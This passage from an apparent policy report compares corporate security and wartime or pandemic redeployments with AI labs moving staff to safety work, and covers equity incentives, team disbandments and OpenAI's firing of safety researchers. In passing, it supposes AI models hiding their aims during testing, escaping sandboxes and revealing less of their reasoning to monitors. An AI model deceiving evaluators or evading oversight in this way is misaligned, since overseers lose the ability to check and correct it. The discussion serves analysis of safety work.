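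David Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, said the first plan hadn't moved fast enough or had the right priority. His comparison is useful because the same company, with much the same leaders, tried to improve its security both with and without a halt. It doesn't prove the halt made the difference, because the second breach was also more embarrassing and customers were watching. The second attempt also didn't prevent new mistakes. In July 2024 Okta released an update that, under certain conditions, let people log in to accounts with very long usernames without the correct password. Okta found and fixed the fault that October.

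SC Media compared McKinnon's February statement to the Gates memo. Unlike Zoom, Okta has since kept updating one public document, a list of its security commitments, most recently on August 26, 2026. Okta writes the list itself and can leave out what went badly.

### Cloudflare's Code Orange

Cloudflare, whose network speeds up and protects other companies' websites, had an outage of more than two hours on November 18, 2025. Another on December 5 lasted 25 minutes and affected 28 percent of the applications behind its network. Both began when a configuration change went to the whole network at once. On December 19, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) announced that fixing this took priority over everything else and that teams could pause any other work. This was mainly reliability work, but it took the same form as a security push.

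The plan involved nearly every product and engineering team, though Cloudflare gave no headcount. It set three goals for the end of March 2026. Configuration changes would go out gradually, as software updates already did. Each system would cope sensibly when another one failed. Staff would be able to reach their emergency tools during an outage, since security controls had delayed their access in both incidents.

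Cloudflare later reported that it had finished. Staff had built Snapstone, a tool that releases configuration changes in stages and reverses them if something goes wrong. They had set up backup access for 18 key services, and more than 200 people practised using it in a drill on April 7, a week after the original deadline. Cloudflare also turned what its engineers had learned into rules, and AI reviewers now check every code change against them. One of the rules would have blocked the code that failed in November.

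Cloudflare's network had more trouble during the effort. A faulty automated routing change leaked internet routes from Miami on January 22, 2026, according to Cloudflare, and another change broke address lookups for some users. Cloudflare hadn't yet finished moving configuration changes to staged release, so these incidents are weak evidence of how well the final system works. They do show that a push may not prevent failures while it is still under way.

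### The procedure the companies shared

Each company put one goal above its other work, said roughly how long the effort would last, stopped at least some product work, and told the public what it had done.

| | Announced length | What happened | What outsiders or later events showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2002 | The month of February | 10 to 12 weeks | Fewer serious bulletins, but Blaster's flaw was in the new release |
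| Zoom, 2020 | 90 days | Ended on schedule | No standard memory protection on video servers until November 2021 |
| Okta, 2023 | 90 days | Hundreds of engineers still on security afterwards | A new login flaw in July 2024 |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | By the end of March 2026 | Drill in April; finished after the deadline | More network trouble before the work was complete |

A single goal seems to help, but its effect is hard to separate from the effect of the authority behind it. One Microsoft insider wrote that a large software company makes big changes only when the boss says it has to. Okta's experience fits this, and so does Microsoft's, since Gates's order followed two security initiatives that had less backing. A single goal also leads people to ignore problems outside it. Zoom concentrated on its new users' complaints, and Anthropic's spring effort similarly overlooked some problems.

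Announcing how long a pause will last makes the order easier to accept, because a product manager can plan around a 90-day delay. But the announced length is a poor guide to when the work will be done. Zoom stopped after its 90 days and left some weaknesses in place. Cloudflare worked to a list of goals and missed its date, which was probably better for customers. Anthropic's exit criteria were closer to Cloudflare's approach. A lab could announce a length so that its teams can plan, and still keep people on the work if it isn't finished by then.

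Stopping specific work has the clearest effect on staff time. Microsoft could train 8,500 people because they weren't also trying to ship Windows. But a freeze doesn't have to cover everything, and Okta's single exception did no obvious harm. The danger is a long list of exceptions, each reasonable by itself. Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative avoided this problem by halting very little work, so outsiders have no good way to tell how much of its claimed effort is new.

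Public reporting kept Zoom's promises visible, and a journalist could notice that Zoom missed a deadline because Yuan had announced one. It was much less useful for finding problems the companies had missed. Zoom's closing report didn't mention the weak video servers, presumably because nobody writing it knew about them. Project Zero found them, and a government board found that Microsoft had drifted away from prioritizing security. The companies' reports are therefore good evidence of what staff did, but not of whether customers were safe.

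### Where the comparison with AI safety holds

Some safety work at an AI lab is nearly the same as the security work these companies did. An engineer who closes a route out of a sandbox can rerun the old attack and see it fail, and she can check a repaired RL environment in much the same way. OpenAI's 2026 security sprint was this type of work, and so was much of Anthropic's spring effort. The Microsoft case is encouraging for such work because thousands of ordinary engineers became useful within weeks.

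Threat modelling also carries over, perhaps better than code review does. Microsoft's staff asked what an attacker could do to a program without knowing who the attacker would be. A lab's staff could likewise ask what an AI agent with bad aims could reach with its current permissions, without first settling whether the agent has such aims. Reassigned product engineers could answer much of that question because they know the company's systems.

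The comparison is weaker when the lab wants to change the model's aims. The Windows engineers learned from a book of known mistakes. Nobody has written an equivalent for alignment, and researchers don't agree on a test that would show a model is aligned.

Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002), written a week after Gates's memo, argued that progress towards trustworthy software is harder to judge than progress on a feature list. Microsoft could score its products on privacy with yes-or-no questions, but Scott Charney, its chief security strategist, said this didn't work for security. He asked in eWeek's *New Security Rules to Raise Windows*, if a developer says he did a security review, "what does that mean?" Microsoft instead counted vulnerabilities, a crude measure that did eventually show a difference between two releases.

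It worked because thousands of outsiders attacked both releases for a year, and because flaws in Windows don't become harder to find when someone tests for them. A model with bad aims may hide them during testing, and few outsiders can study a lab's unreleased models. Repaired code also stays repaired unless someone changes it, whereas further training can undo a change in a model's behaviour, and the lab intends to keep training.

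A lab that copied Zoom's 90-day freeze to work on alignment could finish with many new monitors, training methods and tests and still not know whether its model was any safer. Microsoft learned how well its push had worked by selling the product and counting the security problems that followed. A lab whose model might attack other companies' computers would want to know whether its safety work had succeeded before releasing the model.

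## How companies turned their research to war and to COVID

Microsoft's engineers stopped adding features in 2002 but kept working on Windows. In the Second World War and the COVID-19 pandemic, some companies changed the subject of their research altogether. They changed quickly by their own standards, though governments bought most of what they made, and the researchers mostly used skills they already had.

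### Bell Labs goes from telephones to radar

Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, did little military work before 1940. During the war, nearly all the work at its West Street building in New York was on military electronics, according to WestView News (2013), a local newspaper. Bell Labs' president, Oliver Buckley, told staff in January 1944 that they had finished switching from peacetime to war work in 1942, according to Bell Laboratories (1944), but he gave no percentage. If the switch began in earnest after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, it took about a year.

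Reassigning people accounted for only part of the change. Bell Labs grew from 4,600 staff to 9,000, most of them working six-day weeks, according to an exhibition at Morven, a museum in New Jersey. Even if no one had left, nearly half the staff at the peak would have been new. A lab in an emergency lasting a few months could adopt six-day weeks but could not hire on that scale.

The M9 gun director is the best documented of the hundreds of war projects. It calculated where to point an anti-aircraft gun so that the shell would meet a moving plane. Two physicists, David Parkinson and Clarence Lovell, thought of it after Germany defeated France in 1940. Parkinson had been working on an instrument whose electrical circuit moved a pen across a chart, and he realized a similar circuit could aim a gun. Their managers took the idea to the National Defense Research Committee, a government body that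 sponsored the early development. The head of the department that designed telephone switches then oversaw the redesign for mass production.

According to Bell Laboratories (1943), Buckley said his staff followed the same steps as for any new telephone device, from first experiments to instructions for the user. They worked in three shifts at critical times, but the gun director still took three years to get from approval to the battlefield. The staff needed about a year to build a model for the Army, the Army tested it for another year, and manufacturing took much of the third. The 3,300 different parts alone required 5,000 drawings.

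Bell Labs' predecessor had been much faster in 1917. In late May the Army's chief signal officer asked whether pilots could talk by radio, and by July 2 its engineers had transmitted speech from a plane to the ground. They had foreseen the need and already done considerable experimental work.

Radar also drew on what the telephone engineers knew. In 1940 British scientists showed them the magnetron, a device that generates powerful microwaves. The physicist Luis Alvarez, quoted in Gertner's (2012) history of Bell Labs, said it improved on existing technology by a factor of 3,000. The engineers still had to build a working radar around it, and one essential part was the negative feedback amplifier, which Harold Black had invented at Bell Labs in 1927, according to American Heritage.

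The Army could easily see whether the work had succeeded. At a demonstration of the M9 in 1943, its chief of ordnance said that gunners now shot down a plane with about 90 shells on average, compared with 17,000 in the First World War. He was speaking at a celebration, and guns and shells had improved too, so the M9 can't explain the whole difference, but such a large change would have been hard to miss.

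Some engineers helped the war effort while still working on telephones. Henry Abbott, who designed dial exchanges, described an information desk for the War Department's switchboard, which received a call about every two seconds at busy times. A colleague replaced steel with plywood in telephone booths, which would save more than 300 tons of steel a year. Neither man had to learn a new field. A company that reports a nearly complete shift to emergency work may be counting many jobs like these.

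The return to civilian work was only partial. In 1945 Bell Labs took on the Nike anti-aircraft missile, and it remained a military contractor for decades. It also resumed research that the war had interrupted. William Shockley and Walter Brattain had tried to make a semiconductor amplifier around 1940, before both left to do research on submarine warfare. Brattain and John Bardeen succeeded in December 1947 with the first transistor. The war had delayed the project, but it had also brought funding for research on purer silicon and germanium for radar receivers, and the first transistor was made of germanium. The war therefore probably set the project back by less than the years away suggest.

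MIT's Radiation Laboratory, which the government set up to work on radar, ended more cleanly. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, it employed 3,500 people at its peak and closed on December 31, 1945, when most of its staff returned to universities. Many had academic careers to go back to, and the laboratory had no other business to keep it open.

### Penicillin and the companies that shared it

Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but until the early 1940s chemists couldn't make enough for a clinical trial. It was so scarce that doctors recovered it from patients' urine and used it again, according to *Technology transfer, intellectual property, and the fight for the soul of WHO*. Ten days after Pearl Harbor, the heads of several American drug companies agreed to combine efforts with one another, the government, the military and universities, according to MIT Technology Review.

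Pfizer was well placed to help make penicillin, which comes from a mould. It had made citric acid for food and drinks since 1919 by growing a mould, according to *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History*, so its staff already knew how to keep one alive in a tank. To make penicillin in large tanks, Pfizer cut back its citric acid business and risked letting penicillin spores contaminate the equipment its income depended on.

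The federal government did most of the coordinating on penicillin. The Office of Scientific Research and Development managed 57 research contracts, and the War Production Board worked with 21 companies and five academic groups. The government made the companies license their penicillin patents to it so that no single firm could hold up production. It also paid for some of the factories and let companies deduct the cost of others from their taxable income sooner than usual.

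Rivals who meet to share technical results and plan production can break antitrust law. A 1942 act let the War Production Board's chairman exempt joint actions that he certified as necessary to the war. Penicillin makers could also meet formally on an advisory committee to the board. More than 20 companies took part, and *Alexander Fleming* credits their free exchange of technical information with speeding up manufacturing. British scientists had done the early clinical work, but air raids and shortages of labour and raw materials held back production in Britain.

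| Period | American penicillin output, in billions of units |
|---|---|
| May 1943 | 0.4 |
| All of 1943 | 21 |
| May 1944 | 100 |
| All of 1944 | 1,633 |
| All of 1945 | 7,052 |

Output rose 78-fold from 1943 to 1944, but the companies had agreed to cooperate in December 1941, so they worked for about two years before producing much. The Army took 85 percent of the 1944 output. The annual figures are from HistoryNet. The May 1944 figure is from Time's *Science*, which reported that it was 250 times the figure a year earlier.

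The government also paid for attempts to make penicillin artificially, because some scientists doubted that moulds would ever yield enough. Chemists in dozens of American and British laboratories had money, urgent orders and access to one another's results, but they didn't find a practical method before the war ended. John Sheehan, a chemist at MIT, achieved the first planned full synthesis in 1957. The mould growers had been improving a process that already worked on a small scale, while the chemists needed a discovery. Repairing RL environments is more like the mould growers' job, and detecting hidden goals in a model is more like the chemists'.

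### Project Lightspeed

Before the pandemic, the German company BioNTech worked mainly on cancer vaccines. These vaccines used messenger RNA (mRNA), genetic instructions that tell the body's cells to make a protein, which trains the immune system to recognize it. The company had tested them on about 400 people. According to *Project lightspeed* (Leisinger and Schroeder, 2024), BioNTech's founders, Uğur Şahin and Özlem Türeci, decided on January 25, 2020, to develop a vaccine against the new coronavirus, and Şahin had designed eight candidates by the next day. BioNTech already had a partnership with Pfizer on a flu vaccine.

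| Date in 2020 | Event | Days since the project began |
|---|---|---|
| January 27 | Project Lightspeed begins | 0 |
| March 17 | BioNTech and Pfizer announce their collaboration | 50 |
| April 23 | First volunteer receives a candidate vaccine | 87 |
| July 27 | Large trial begins | 182 |
| November 8 | First result from the large trial | 286 |
| December 8 | First person vaccinated outside a trial | 316 |

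Accounts differ on how many people moved. Time reported that Şahin gave the order to a team of 40, which grew to more than 200. Sifted, a publication about European startups, put the number assigned at 500. Time's figure may include only the core team. BioNTech had about 1,300 employees, so the team started at about 3 percent of the company, a share similar to that of the 150 engineers at Anthropic, and grew to between 15 and 38 percent. Many people cancelled ski holidays, and the company ran day and night shifts, according to the European Investment Bank, which had lent it money.

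Much of the time BioNTech saved was waiting time. The German regulator met the company within about a week instead of the usual three months and accepted interim results from animal tests. Staff gave the animals their doses one week apart instead of three. The regulator refused to let the company give a volunteer a small dose before it had any results from the animal safety tests. BioNTech also sent its vaccine candidates to Pfizer the day after the two companies signed a letter of intent, when drafting a full contract would normally have taken at least six months. This put at risk the most valuable property of a company that had run up more than €400 million of debt in 11 years.

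Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, put about $2 billion into its COVID vaccine, roughly 4 percent of the company's revenue the year before. He turned down government research money because he expected officials to want a say in how Pfizer spent it. He also waived the usual committees and made the decisions himself. In *Pfizer's CEO thinks a vaccine-resistant COVID variant is 'likely'* (Leaf, 2021), he said that failure would have been very painful but wouldn't have been the end of Pfizer.

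BioNTech was too small to take such a loss alone. It received €375 million from the German government, according to *BioNTech made €19B in 2021* (Buntz, 2026). In July 2020 the United States agreed to pay Pfizer and BioNTech $1.95 billion for the first 100 million doses if regulators authorized the vaccine, according to BioWorld. Pfizer therefore still bore the risk that the vaccine would fail, but much less risk that a working vaccine would go unsold.

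The test of success was as clear as the Army's. By the first analysis, 94 of the 43,538 volunteers had caught COVID, of whom 90 had received the placebo and four the vaccine.

Manufacturing required more retraining than the research did. Pfizer had made about 200 million vaccine doses a year and had to make about 3 billion, according to Fortune. BioNTech bought a factory in Marburg, Germany, and trained its more than 300 employees in completely new processes, according to Healthcare Mittelhessen. They already knew how to make medicines to strict standards, so they had less to learn than new hires would have.

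### Merck's two attempts

Merck, one of the world's largest vaccine makers, announced two COVID vaccine candidates in May 2020. It based one on the same altered virus as its Ebola vaccine, so its researchers were also working close to what they knew. In early trials both candidates produced weaker immune responses than catching the disease does, and Merck dropped them in January 2021. Related experience had made the attempt quick but didn't make the vaccines work, though Merck had a clear enough answer to stop after about eight months.

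In March 2021 Merck agreed to help make the COVID vaccine of a rival, Johnson & Johnson. The US government brokered the deal and offered Merck up to about $269 million to adapt its factories. With government funding, spare capacity and no competing product, Merck had about the best conditions a company could have for helping a rival. The partnership still broke down, and by 2022 the two companies were in arbitration over their contracts.

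### What the vaccine work displaced

When BioNTech turned to its COVID vaccine, it most likely protected work that was well advanced and delayed work that hadn't reached patients. The news agency AFP reported in November 2020 that the company's teams had put their cancer work on hold since January (Medical Xpress, 2020), but that seems too strong. Projekt Lightspeed, an exhibition about the vaccine, describes Şahin's order as redirecting all of the company's resources, but adds that specialized teams kept developing cancer treatments. In its first-quarter results, BioNTech (2020) gave priority to clinical trials that were already running and acknowledged that the pandemic had affected the timing of some first-in-human trials.

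Moving staff may not have caused the delays. Many hospitals stopped enrolling patients in trials unrelated to COVID in the spring of 2020 to limit infections and free their own staff, so BioNTech might have had to postpone some trials even if it had not worked on the coronavirus. The company's statements don't show how much of the delay each cause accounted for.

Bourla said in June 2020 that he had given the COVID vaccine disproportionate weight over Pfizer's other projects, according to Scrip's *Pfizer’s Bourla On COVID-19 Vaccine*. He called delaying a cancer medicine by a month terrible, but not comparable to delaying a COVID vaccine by two or three. Pfizer also said it had a group of virologists, chemists and other experts who worked only on the pandemic, but gave no headcount.

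The emergency helped some of the research it had displaced. Bourla told Leaf that in nine months Pfizer had learned things about mRNA that would normally have taken years, and he expected a flu vaccine much sooner as a result. BioNTech made €19 billion in 2021, and it was returning to cancer research in 2026 with €16.8 billion in cash. A lab that moved its pretraining researchers to safety work might learn something useful for its next model, but it would be unlikely to get a windfall like BioNTech's.

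Employees had less protection than the research did. BioNTech was cutting 1,860 jobs as it returned to cancer work. Pfizer laid off staff at its vaccine research campus in Pearl River, New York, as demand for its COVID products collapsed, according to Rockland County Business Journal's *Layoffs At Pearl River’s Pfizer Campus And Elsewhere Signal A Reset*. It isn't clear how many of these people had worked on the COVID vaccine.

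### Which conditions hold for an AI company

| Condition | Bell Labs | Penicillin makers | BioNTech and Pfizer | AI company moving staff to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying customer | The armed forces | The Army, then civilian hospitals | Governments, which ordered in advance | Some for security, hardly any for alignment |
| Protection from loss | Government sponsorship; a telephone monopoly | Public money for factories, tax relief | German funding for BioNTech; Pfizer's size | Revenue covers the wages, but nothing covers a lost lead |
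| Rivals in the same emergency | It had almost no rivals | Yes, under one government board | Yes, though they raced each other | Only if they also see an emergency |
| Clear test of success | Shells fired per plane | Units produced | Infections in a trial | Yes for closing a sandbox, no for a model's aims |
| Skills close to the old work | Mostly | Yes for fermentation | Yes | Yes for security and RL environments, less so for research |

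The wartime companies worried less than an AI lab would about losing customers to competitors. AT&T had a near monopoly on American telephone service, so nobody could take its customers while its engineers worked on radar. Carmakers did compete, but the government stopped civilian car production in February 1942, so none of them lost sales to a rival by building tanks. Nothing comparable protects an AI company. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, Anthropic continued training.

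Governments can remove some legal obstacles quickly. In March 2020 the US antitrust agencies promised to answer companies' questions about joint COVID projects within seven days. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the government can also sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies and give them a defence against antitrust claims. It used this power in 2020 for an agreement on protective equipment and other medical supplies. It could try the same for AI companies that wanted to share safety results, although permission alone wouldn't give them a reason to cooperate.

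Protection from lawsuits would be harder to copy. In 2020 the US government shielded the makers of COVID vaccines from most lawsuits over harm the vaccines might cause. This made sense because the government wanted companies to release a product quickly, and none of them had made the virus. In an AI emergency, the danger would come from the company's own model, and the company might have to hold back its product. A general shield from lawsuits would weaken one of its reasons to do that. A narrower shield could still be useful, for example to protect a lab that promptly shared details of a flaw with its rivals.

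A lab can pay for a redeployment more easily than BioNTech could pay for a vaccine. A move like Anthropic's costs about $45 million in wages, which is small next to Pfizer's $2 billion. But Pfizer's spending might give it a product to sell. Safety work earns a lab money when customers want secure software or when a dangerous model would otherwise be unfit for sale. Otherwise, it mostly benefits people who aren't paying the lab.

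A government could in principle be the customer that safety work lacks, as it was for penicillin and the COVID vaccines. It could hire an AI company to harden its own systems, and have outside testers try to break in before paying. It would have more trouble buying alignment. The United States could order 100 million doses of an unfinished vaccine because a regulator would use infection counts to decide whether the vaccine worked. No regulator has a comparable way to check a company's claim that its model is aligned.

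## Why researchers stay on capabilities work

For BioNTech's staff in 2020, the urgent work, developing a COVID-19 vaccine, was also the work most likely to make the company rich. At an AI lab, the urgent work and the most profitable work may be different. An engineer who spends three months on safety work may miss a model release, lose access to chips, and return to a team that has reorganized without her.

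### Equity and the share price

Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83, and they began trading on November 19, 2026. Employees held around 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, according to Cameron (2026), *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimated that about 5,100 of the 5,300 employees held equity worth more than $1 million. The research firm Sacra gave a lower estimate of about 2,800 people, including former employees, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. Sacra counted only vested equity, which staff have already earned the right to keep.

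These holdings give staff a reason to want the next model out on time, but they hardly affect one engineer's choice of work. Her options are worth the same on any team, and she can't move the share price by herself. Moving many people at once could affect the price. At the offer price, employees' combined stake was worth about $232 billion. If a redeployment delayed a model and lowered the share price by 1 percent, staff would lose about $2.3 billion, roughly 50 times the wages of the engineers Anthropic moved in the spring. The earliest employees, who hold the most, would lose the most, and some of them presumably advise on such decisions.

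A serious accident would also lower the share price, so the same holdings give staff some reason to favour safety work. It is hard to tell which incentive is stronger. Anthropic's shares fell 13 percent from open to close on their first day of trading, during a broad market sell-off.

A company about to sell shares has a particular reason to avoid delays. Ryan reported, citing Fortune, that OpenAI is preparing for a possible listing in early 2027. Anthropic's experience is mildly reassuring, because it stopped work on most new features about seven months before its listing and still raised a record $81.3 billion. But its products had time to catch up in those seven months, and a redeployment one month before a listing might worry investors more.

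Equity mostly ties people to the company rather than to a team. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*, Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, said that very few people had left Anthropic, because staff knew what they would give up. The listing loosens that tie, because employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their shares on the first day and another 35 percent after the first results. People with millions in cash can afford to leave, or to choose work for reasons other than money.

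After those two openings, most staff have to schedule their sales in advance, and many have to wait 60 days after making a plan before they can sell. One purpose of these rules is to let executives speak more openly about sensitive matters, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. In an emergency, this could let a manager tell engineers what had gone wrong with a model without giving them a chance to sell right away.

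Equity can also discourage criticism. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that until 2024, OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their vested equity if they criticized the company. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. Before that, Daniel Kokotajlo had given up equity to be free to criticize OpenAI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. People who work on safety are more likely than others to learn something they want to say publicly, so they stand to lose more from such terms.

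### Pay and rivals' offers

Rival companies pay enormous sums for people who can build models. Kahn and Goldman (2026) write in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that Meta had reportedly offered packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and even billions. In January 2026, three members of the founding team at that startup, Thinking Machines Lab, returned to OpenAI. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with its staff said the departures had more to do with money than anything else.

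A researcher who hopes for an offer like that wants to have done recent work on a strong model. Three months on safety would probably do little harm to her prospects, but a year might, because training methods change quickly. Labs also compete for safety staff. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026 to run its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of labs' pay for safety and capabilities researchers of similar seniority, so it isn't clear how much money a permanent move would cost.

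Job offers from rivals also limit what a lab can achieve by ordering researchers to move to safety work. An engineer who objects to the move can resign and soon be building models for a competitor, in which case the lab would lose her from both capabilities and safety work.

### Credit, chips and standing

If a researcher spends three months looking for hidden goals in a model and finds none, a promotion committee can't easily tell whether she did excellent work or missed something. The labs don't publish promotion rates by type of work, so the evidence on whether this affects careers is indirect. At OpenAI, leading a safety team has been an insecure job. Scandinaro had run the Preparedness team for about five months when he moved to a narrower role working on AI that improves itself.

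Researchers need chips to run experiments. Kahn and Goldman suggest that a shortage of chips may be one reason people leave young AI companies for established ones. Access to chips can also keep researchers on capabilities teams. If managers allocate compute by project, a researcher who moves to safety loses her share and has to rely on whatever the safety team can spare.

Standing among colleagues is harder to document, but OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 gives some idea of it. After the board fired Altman, 95 percent of staff signed a letter demanding his return. Transformer noted that Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, and three others known for their safety concerns appear not to have signed. All four had left by the middle of May 2024. Their departures don't show that colleagues shunned them, and one of the four, Leopold Aschenbrenner, was reportedly fired over an alleged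 leak. But an engineer considering a move to safety work that spring could reasonably have concluded that the safety researchers had lost an argument with the rest of the company.

Some researchers work on capabilities because they believe in it. They may expect better models to cure diseases, or think that nobody can make a powerful AI safe without first building one. Altman expressed a version of this view in September 2026, saying that spending more on safety would let OpenAI "continue to progress model capability a lot", according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. An engineer who agrees with him might accept a short safety posting as the quickest way back to building models. She would be less willing to accept one that led to a lasting slowdown, and extra pay probably wouldn't change her mind.

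Departures strengthen these beliefs within a company, because each time someone worried about AI leaves, the remaining staff are, on average, a little less worried. Transformer counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left OpenAI by May 2024.

### Managers who lend staff

A manager can agree that the emergency is real and still have good reasons to keep her engineers. Suppose she has 20 engineers and six months to finish part of the next model. If she lends five to the safety team for three months, she loses 15 of her 120 person-months. Either everyone works about 14 percent harder or the project finishes about three weeks late. She is responsible for the delay, while the safety team gets most of the credit for whatever her engineers fix.

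She is therefore likely to send her newest people, or to ask the ones she sends to keep checking on their old projects. She may also worry that they won't come back, since about half of the engineers who finished Google's reliability rotation stayed in their new field.

Anthropic paused most new product features, so product managers who lost staff no longer had to meet the deadlines for those features. It hasn't said whether it also extended the schedules of research managers who gave up pretraining and RL staff. An order that names the people to move should also say which deadline will be extended as a result. The team receiving the staff could ask for particular people, and an executive above both managers could settle disagreements within a day.

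### The compute promise and the safety teams

Six sources told Kahn that the Superalignment team never received close to the 20 percent of compute, over four years, that OpenAI had promised it in July 2023. It got a far smaller amount in a budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between budgets, executives routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, passed on the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's questions. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team got around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

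One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20 percent. If OpenAI meant 5 percent a year, the team should have had about 4 percent by the time it closed, at least twice the 1 or 2 percent the New Yorker reported. If OpenAI meant to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, that amount was on schedule. A promise this vague does little to help a researcher decide whether to change teams.

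The sources disagreed about the cause of the team's chip shortage. Five said access got worse after the board crisis, in which Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, voted to fire Altman. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Leike's public criticism by thanking him and promising to keep improving OpenAI's safety work, with more emphasis on testing the models it was developing.

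OpenAI has since reorganized several other teams with safety or mission duties.

| Team | Its work | What happened | Its people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI much smarter than people | OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, ten months after announcing it | About 25 remaining staff moved to other teams |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for very capable AI | OpenAI dissolved it in 2024 | Moved to other teams, or left |
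| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's mission of benefiting all of humanity | OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026, less than a year and a half after creating it | Seven people moved to other teams; its leader became chief futurist |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks | The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded it in late July 2026; OpenAI denies this | Senior staff in existing teams took over areas such as biology and cybersecurity |

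The Mission Alignment details come from Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Despite its name, that team didn't do technical alignment research, so its closure is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats such research. The Preparedness dispute is partly about wording. TNW stood by its description of the new arrangement and said nobody appeared to have lost a job, but admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

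Whether a security team will exist in two years hardly matters to an engineer who spends three months securing servers. A researcher starting a long project on deception has more to lose, because a reorganization could end the project halfway. OpenAI has also broken up teams unrelated to safety, including Sora and robotics. This record of disbanding teams covers only OpenAI. Google DeepMind has kept a safety team for many years, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have disbanded a comparable one.

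### The October 2026 firings

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had led an influential paper on monitoring AI models through their chain of thought. On September 1, The Information reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking, and OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and the company fired them a week later, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story published by Hindustan Times.

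OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement on October 9, which Financial Express published in full, the company described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had discussed in an open letter. It said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and say they never received a written explanation of what they were accused of mishandling. Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI's leaders cited the disappearing messages the two had used on the messaging app Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Balesni says he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt, who denies leaking anything. OpenAI says that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't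 the only reason for the firings.

Wang says OpenAI told her the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked it to remove the access nearly a year earlier. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself, so its complaint against her is unclear.

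Outsiders can't settle the matter while OpenAI keeps the details private, and it may have legal reasons for doing so. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi accepted that possibility but wrote that most outsiders who had discussed the case believed the researchers. The remaining staff's beliefs matter more for a redeployment. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. He has an interest in saying so, but frightened staff would be unlikely to confirm it publicly.

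Any such fear would affect some safety jobs much more than others. An engineer fixing a sandbox escape rarely needs to talk to anyone outside the company, while someone working with outside auditors has to decide every day what to tell them. The researchers therefore asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with such groups. Anthropic has done some of this. When it gave METR staff access similar to that of its employees, it told employees to share information with them except in certain categories, such as model design.

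The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their firing as an excuse to end outside reviews, but that hasn't happened. On November 16 the company signed agreements with four independent assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the terms still fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised.

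### Evidence that staff will move

In July 2026 employees of the leading labs signed a letter asking the US government to pace AI development. Wang later counted 1,386 signers and guessed that they were 8 to 10 percent of all frontier lab staff. Nearly 400 worked at OpenAI, according to the fired researchers, and Anthropic says that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees signed. Signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs, and a slowdown that applied to every company would not put the signers' own employer behind. Some signers, including Wang, already worked on safety. But if just a third of OpenAI's signers were capabilities or product staff willing to move, that would be more than 130 people, almost as many as the product engineers Anthropic moved.

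Anthropic's spring effort is better evidence because people changed jobs. Benson's remark suggests not many employees resigned that year, but if a tenth of the 150 engineers had quit in protest, those 15 departures would barely have changed the company's total. Anthropic hasn't said how many people volunteered or objected.

Safety work can also help capabilities researchers meet their own deadlines, because misbehaving models delay training, as Anthropic's rollback and its pause of risky RL environments showed. An RL manager who has lost weeks to a pause has a selfish reason to lend two engineers to the people building the monitors that would end it. Managers don't have this incentive when a model hides its aims and scores well, because such a model causes no delay until someone catches it.

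### What a lab could offer

Holding pay constant is cheap because an engineer's salary and share awards would normally continue anyway. The company would mainly need to protect any bonus that depends on a launch. If such bonuses came to 20 percent of wages, protecting them for 150 people over three months would cost about $9 million at Anthropic's average wage. No lab has said whether it did this in 2026. A special bonus for joining the safety work would probably achieve little at a company where many people have millions of dollars in shares.

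Anthropic has tried a form of guaranteed return, in which teams went back to their old work once they met their exit criteria. Exit criteria suit security repairs, where a team can tell when it has finished. Nobody can write such criteria for deception research, so a researcher who moved to it would need a fixed end date instead. A guarantee is also worth little if the company dissolves her old team while she is away. The company could instead guarantee her a choice of several capabilities teams when she returns.

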